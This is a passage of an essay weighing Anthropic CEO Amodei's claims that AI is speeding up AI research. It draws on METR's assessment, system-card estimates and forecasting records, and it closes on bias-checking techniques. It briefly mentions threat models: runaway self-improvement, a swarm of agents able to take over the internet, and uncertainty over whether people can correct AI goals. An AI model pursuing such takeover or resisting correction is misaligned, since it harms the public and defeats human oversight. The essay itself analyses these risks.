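The measures Amodei announced on 30 November are easier to assess. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. In the essay announcing this, he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Amodei called this delay "very substantial",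 and more than 100 employees moved to safety work.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models will come between the start of runaway self-improvement and the dangerous point. Waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days. Six weeks is also less than an eighth of one year, the shorter of the periods that Amodei said would make a real difference.

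Investors didn't seem to think the measures were expensive either. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, though share prices move for many reasons and Anthropic's had fallen below $83 the week before. The delay is a real sacrifice, and a larger one than most companies have made voluntarily. But it is small enough that a company mainly concerned with its reputation might also have made it, so it should raise a reader's trust in Amodei only a little.

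### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic's own figures are consistent with what Amodei said. In September it published an index of the share of its AI research that its model Claude "leads", which had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic cautioned that its own models had made the ratings, and people still supervised the work. The index also measures who does the research, not how fast models improve. If Claude took over tasks that people had done just as quickly, the index would rise even though progress had not sped up.

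More direct estimates appeared in system cards, the reports that companies publish on a new model's abilities and risks. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, though this is still Anthropic's own estimate.

Outsiders with less access were less impressed. In September the writer Ramez Naam asked where the "intelligence explosion" was, and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration is real, but admits that someone who looks only at released models can argue that there was one jump and otherwise no change of pace. Because Naam's evidence is about OpenAI, it weakens Amodei's claim that the acceleration is happening across the industry more than his claim about Anthropic.

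The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August to October, METR examined test scores for unreleased models and data on staff and computing power, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

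| Estimate | Speed relative to before |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis of test scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR, with other assumptions about the tests | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 |

METR's team did not fully agree, and said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two reasons the estimate could be too high: the tests cover tasks that are easy to grade, and Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these polls very little weight because an engineer who writes code faster may still have to wait for the same training run.

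The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than the speed. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it. It tentatively estimates that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was the biggest factor. METR also dates the acceleration from October 2025, well before the summer Amodei mentioned.

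Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, and he accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. His reason is plausible, but a company hiding something embarrassing would give the same one.

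METR has a stake as well. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Amodei's September essay named METR as an example of the evaluators he wanted inside every company, and a finding of rapid acceleration makes such evaluators look more necessary. But Mowshowitz writes that METR's staff had not expected much acceleration, and people are less likely to have distorted the evidence in favor of a result that surprised them.

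### What a reader should believe about the claim

Suppose the reader thinks METR would report a clear speed-up with probability 0.7 if there had been one and 0.1 if there hadn't. METR's report then has a likelihood ratio of 7, which raises her confidence in a speed-up from the 60% she reached on Amodei's word to about 91%. Without Amodei's essay, the report would have raised it from 50% to 88%. These numbers are illustrative, and the two sources aren't fully independent because METR relied on data that Anthropic supplied. Still, Amodei's motives hardly mattered to this part of his argument once METR had reported.

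She should therefore think it very likely that Anthropic's models are improving faster on tasks with clear answers than they were in 2024 and 2025. A reasonable best guess is that the pace has doubled, and AI's help is probably now the main cause. She should be much less sure that the same is true of the whole industry, or of research whose results are hard to grade.

This somewhat strengthens Amodei's case for a slowdown, because faster progress leaves less time to solve safety problems. But METR did not measure whether an extra year of safety research would greatly reduce the danger. Amodei is well informed on that question but has a large financial interest, and other well-informed people disagree with him in both directions. His interests matter most when he proposes particular rules, such as how long a waiting period should be or which companies it should cover.

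### What a track record can show

Past accuracy is worth looking for because accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that in a large forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies, about 70% of the forecasters who ranked in the top 2% one year did so again the next.

In his essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months (by September 2027 at the latest), a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Because he said only that a swarm "could" do this, a year without such an attack would not prove him wrong. Testing agents on a simulated network would be a fairer check.

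Forecasters have erred in both directions on the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes AI rapidly automating its own development, with human extinction as one possible ending. When its authors graded their early predictions, they found that progress had been slower than they had forecast. They had an interest in a better grade, which makes this one easier to believe. A reader might reasonably expect new abilities somewhat earlier than the institute's median expert does and somewhat later than *AI 2027* did. Any adjustment should be small, though, because Mowshowitz calculates that the speed-up METR found is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline.

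These records say little about catastrophe. If a catastrophe would require very capable AI, then:

P(catastrophe) = P(very capable AI) × P(catastrophe, given very capable AI)

A good record on benchmarks is evidence about the first term on the right. Suppose it persuades two people to raise that term from 50% to 90%. If one of them thinks the second term is 2%, her estimate of catastrophe rises from 1% to 1.8%. If the other thinks it is 50%, his rises from 25% to 45%. They now agree about what AI will be able to do, but his estimate of catastrophe is still 25 times hers. The forecasters in the eight-week adversarial collaboration were in a similar position, since both groups expected AI to outperform people at most cognitive work by 2100.

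The second term depends on what goals AI systems acquire and whether people can correct them. Nobody has a track record on either question. Someone who correctly predicted the next benchmark score may understand these questions better than other people, or may only be good at extrapolating trends.

### Checking one's own side

A critic who calls Amodei's essay marketing should ask whether he would also have called it marketing if Amodei had written that progress was steady and the technology safe. If so, his verdict doesn't depend on what the essay says. A campaigner who quotes the essay with approval should ask whether she would have trusted Amodei if he had reported no acceleration.

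In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People who received no special instructions thought better of the study they agreed with and ended up with more extreme opinions. Asking people to be objective and unbiased made little difference. But the bias largely disappeared among those told to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the same study the same way if it had found the opposite. The experiment was short, and the researchers had just told people what to do, so it can't show how many would keep asking themselves this on their own.

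Having to explain oneself can also help. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that people think more self-critically when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who know what the audience thinks tend to shift towards it, and those who have already committed themselves mostly look for ways to defend what they said. But people in the AI dispute usually explain themselves to colleagues, donors or followers whose opinions they know well.

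Paying people for correct answers can reduce bias in their answers to some questions. In experiments that John Bullock and colleagues published in 2015, small payments reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions about politics by more than half. Some of the original gap was probably people cheering for their party rather than stating sincere beliefs, so the payments may have changed what people said more than what they thought. Paying for correct answers also requires that somebody can check them soon. An institute could pay people for accurate forecasts of next year's test scores, but it couldn't pay anyone for correctly predicting human extinction.

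### The bias blind spot

People are bad at correcting for their own biases by looking inward. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross found in 2002 that people rated themselves as less prone to a range of biases than the average American, a tendency they called the bias blind spot. In one of their studies, participants who had rated themselves as better than average read a description of the better-than-average bias, and most still insisted that their ratings were accurate. Pronin's later work suggests that people judge whether others are biased by their behaviour, but judge themselves by looking for a biased thought. They rarely find one, because a bias usually makes an argument seem strong without leaving any other trace.

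Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found in 2012 that people with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, a slightly larger bias blind spot. People without a blind spot were also no better at avoiding the biases, so admitting to a bias doesn't remove it. Herd, who spent years studying these biases professionally, writes in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* that he doubts he is close to correcting all of his own.

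The better remedies work even for somebody who feels impartial. In November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast its models are improving. Before reading it, a reader could write down which figures would make her favour a slowdown more or less, and give the note to somebody whose opinion of AI she doesn't know.
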